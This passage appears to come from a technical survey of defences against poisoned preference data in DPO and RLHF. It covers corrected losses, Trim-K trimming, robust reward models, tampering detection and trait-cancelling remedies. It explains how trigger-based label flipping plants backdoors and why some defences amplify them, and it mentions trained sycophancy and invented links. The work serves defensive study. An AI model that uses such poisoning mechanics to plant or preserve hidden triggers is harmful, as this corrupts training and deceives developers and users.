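The average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the DPO loss with no false labels. The two losses are equal for any policy and any $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the random errors cancel over many pairs.

The correction makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the possible error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 when 10% of the labels are false and 5 when 40% are. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so making up for this would take about 1.6 times as much data in the first case and 25 times as much in the second. The proof covers log-linear policies, which roughly correspond to training only a model's last layer. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's preference data with added noise, the corrected loss outperformed ordinary DPO.

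An attacker with a trigger doesn't flip labels at random. Let $q$ be the share of false labels on one kind of prompt, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}}$ the loss for the honest preference and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{false}}$ the loss for the reverse. Averaged over those prompts, the corrected loss becomes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon-q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}} + (q-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{false}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

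If $q = \varepsilon$ everywhere, the second term is zero and only the honest preference remains. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, 212 of about 42,500 labels were false, an overall rate of 0.005. But every prompt with the trigger had a false label, so $q$ was 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. On the triggered prompts, the corrected loss is about $1.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{false}} - 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}}$, which trains the model towards the harmful answer slightly more strongly than plain DPO would.

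A more cautious setting of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ makes this worse, raising the weight on the false preference to 1.125. The correction gives each label more weight and relies on other labels for similar prompts to cancel the mistakes, but here there are no other labels for similar prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by testing on held-out data, but held-out pairs from the same source would contain the same trigger with the same false labels.

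Distributionally robust methods train the policy for the worst case among preference distributions close to the observed one, and they don't need a known flip rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a version that works with ordinary training methods, and warns that earlier versions used approximations that might undermine their guarantees.

### Guarantees against a limited number of false labels

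A stronger kind of guarantee lets the attacker choose which labels to flip and limits only how many. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give one for log-linear policies. They had already shown that flipping a label in such a policy shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift is

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

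where $\psi$ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers that describe them. Swapping the two answers doesn't change $s_i$, so a developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. The defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible damage and trains on the rest.

If the attacker flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the flipped labels that remain can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $\delta$ is the largest $s_i$ among the remaining pairs. Removing honest pairs adds a second error, which the paper also bounds.

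Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and up to 100 flips, the 100 most dangerous pairs have an average $s_i$ of 1.5, and $\delta$ is 0.5. Ordinary DPO could shift by up to 0.015. With Trim-K, the surviving flips can cause a shift of at most 0.005, but the bound on the error from lost honest data is 0.020, for a total of 0.025. The simple version of the guarantee is therefore weaker than the bound for DPO with no defence, and this is true for any choice of numbers. The error from trimming may be far below its bound in practice, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the case for Trim-K depends on experiments.

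They tested it by flipping 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, which they call a severe stress test. The policy was a small log-linear model built on text features, not a full language model. The score measures how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data.

| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest $s_i$ | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Flips pairs chosen to reach a particular policy | 0.130 | 0.118 |

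In the second row, both versions also include a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against an attacker with a specific goal, it improved the score by only 9%. In smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than it prevented, and most of the poisoned-feedback experiments on language models used poisoning rates of 10% or less. The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, trimming discards more honest data.

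Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* for systems that keep collecting feedback as they learn. Their algorithm raises its reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many comparisons the attacker can change, so it keeps trying options that false feedback would otherwise rule out. The proof needs a known limit on the attacker, and the experiments are simulations. In a chatbot, the extra exploration would presumably give users more answers that the system currently rates as poor.

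Proofs about corrupted preferences also need checking. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that an earlier set of guarantees either was looser than necessary or rested on proofs with gaps.

### Reward models that average or discard information

A developer can also try to build a reward model that ignores irrelevant features of an answer. Hahm and colleagues tested three such designs against alignment tampering, in which a bias spreads because the model's better answers happen to share it:

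- WARM trains several reward models with different settings and averages their weights.
- InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score, in the hope that irrelevant details will drop out.
- RRM adds artificial training pairs designed to separate real responses to the prompt from irrelevant features.

The bias was again a keyword, present in 19% of answers before training. The table shows how common the keyword became during PPO and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones.

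| Reward model | Highest share with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two designs that slowed the bias also greatly reduced the improvement in quality. When the researchers instead used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, all three increased the bias about equally.

Averaging fails here because all the reward models learned the same error from the same labels. If every model overrates the keyword by 0.6 points and also makes independent random errors of about 0.3, averaging nine models cuts the random part to 0.1 but leaves the 0.6 unchanged. Averaging should help more against errors that differ between models, such as the quirks that Bai and colleagues found in a single reward model by splitting their data.

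Collecting fresh comparisons from the trained policy and retraining the reward model also helped, but with a trade-off. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round largely held it back, because by then most of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers and the labels no longer favoured it. However, quality also improved more slowly in that round.

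Some of this trade-off comes from the experiment's design, since the starting model could hardly write a good answer without the keyword. If the link between bias and quality were weaker, the same defences might reduce quality less.

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect tampering. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 answers and checked whether the high-scoring and low-scoring ones formed two distinct clusters in a language model's internal representation. They found clear clusters for 50 prompts with the tampered model and for two prompts with an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the 50 prompts was the trigger.

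The method is much less useful for testing individual prompts. It ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it wrongly flagged 56% of harmless prompts. It also looks for two sharply different kinds of answer, which a subtler bias might not produce. Checking 200 prompts took more than 100,000 sampled answers.

### Cancelling a trait during training

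A developer who already knows which trait to prevent can account for it during training. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits including cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and frequent mentions of goblins. They poisoned both stages, rewriting SFT answers to show the trait and using DPO pairs in which only the preferred answer showed it. They then tried four remedies during DPO.

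Two of these remedies make the unwanted trait more likely during training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait, and activation steering pushes the model's internal state towards it. Because the instruction or push already helps produce the trait found in the preferred answers, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the instruction or push after training, and the trait should then disappear. The other two remedies subtract a score for the trait from the reward or delete the words that express it.

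All four reduced the planted traits, but the researchers knew exactly what they had planted and built their detectors from separate examples of it. A developer facing a real attack wouldn't have that advantage.

The remedies were less reliable on problems that came with the Dolci data:

- Suppressing one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually suppressed others, such as tables and emojis. Sparse-autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the habit.
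- Subtracting a score from the reward was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit.
- Pushing the internal state towards refusal on preferred answers partly backfired. The trained model responded less to the same push afterwards, as if training had found a way round it. Applying the push to the rejected answers worked better.
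- General sycophancy fell only to its level after SFT. A stronger correction reduced accuracy on standard tests without reducing sycophancy further.

The team also tried to remove four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, such as flattering users who ask about speculative physics. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in inventing web links on sensitive topics was statistically significant. This is discouraging for defence against backdoors, which are also tied to particular kinds of prompt, although the researchers did not test a backdoor.

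### What laboratories say they use

Laboratories report using at least two of these measures, but they don't describe either as a defence against an attacker. One is retraining in rounds, as in Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022. Hahm and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as another example. The stated benefits were a better model and a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes.

The other is data filtering, which OpenAI used against ChatGPT's goblin habit, though too late to keep it out of the next model.
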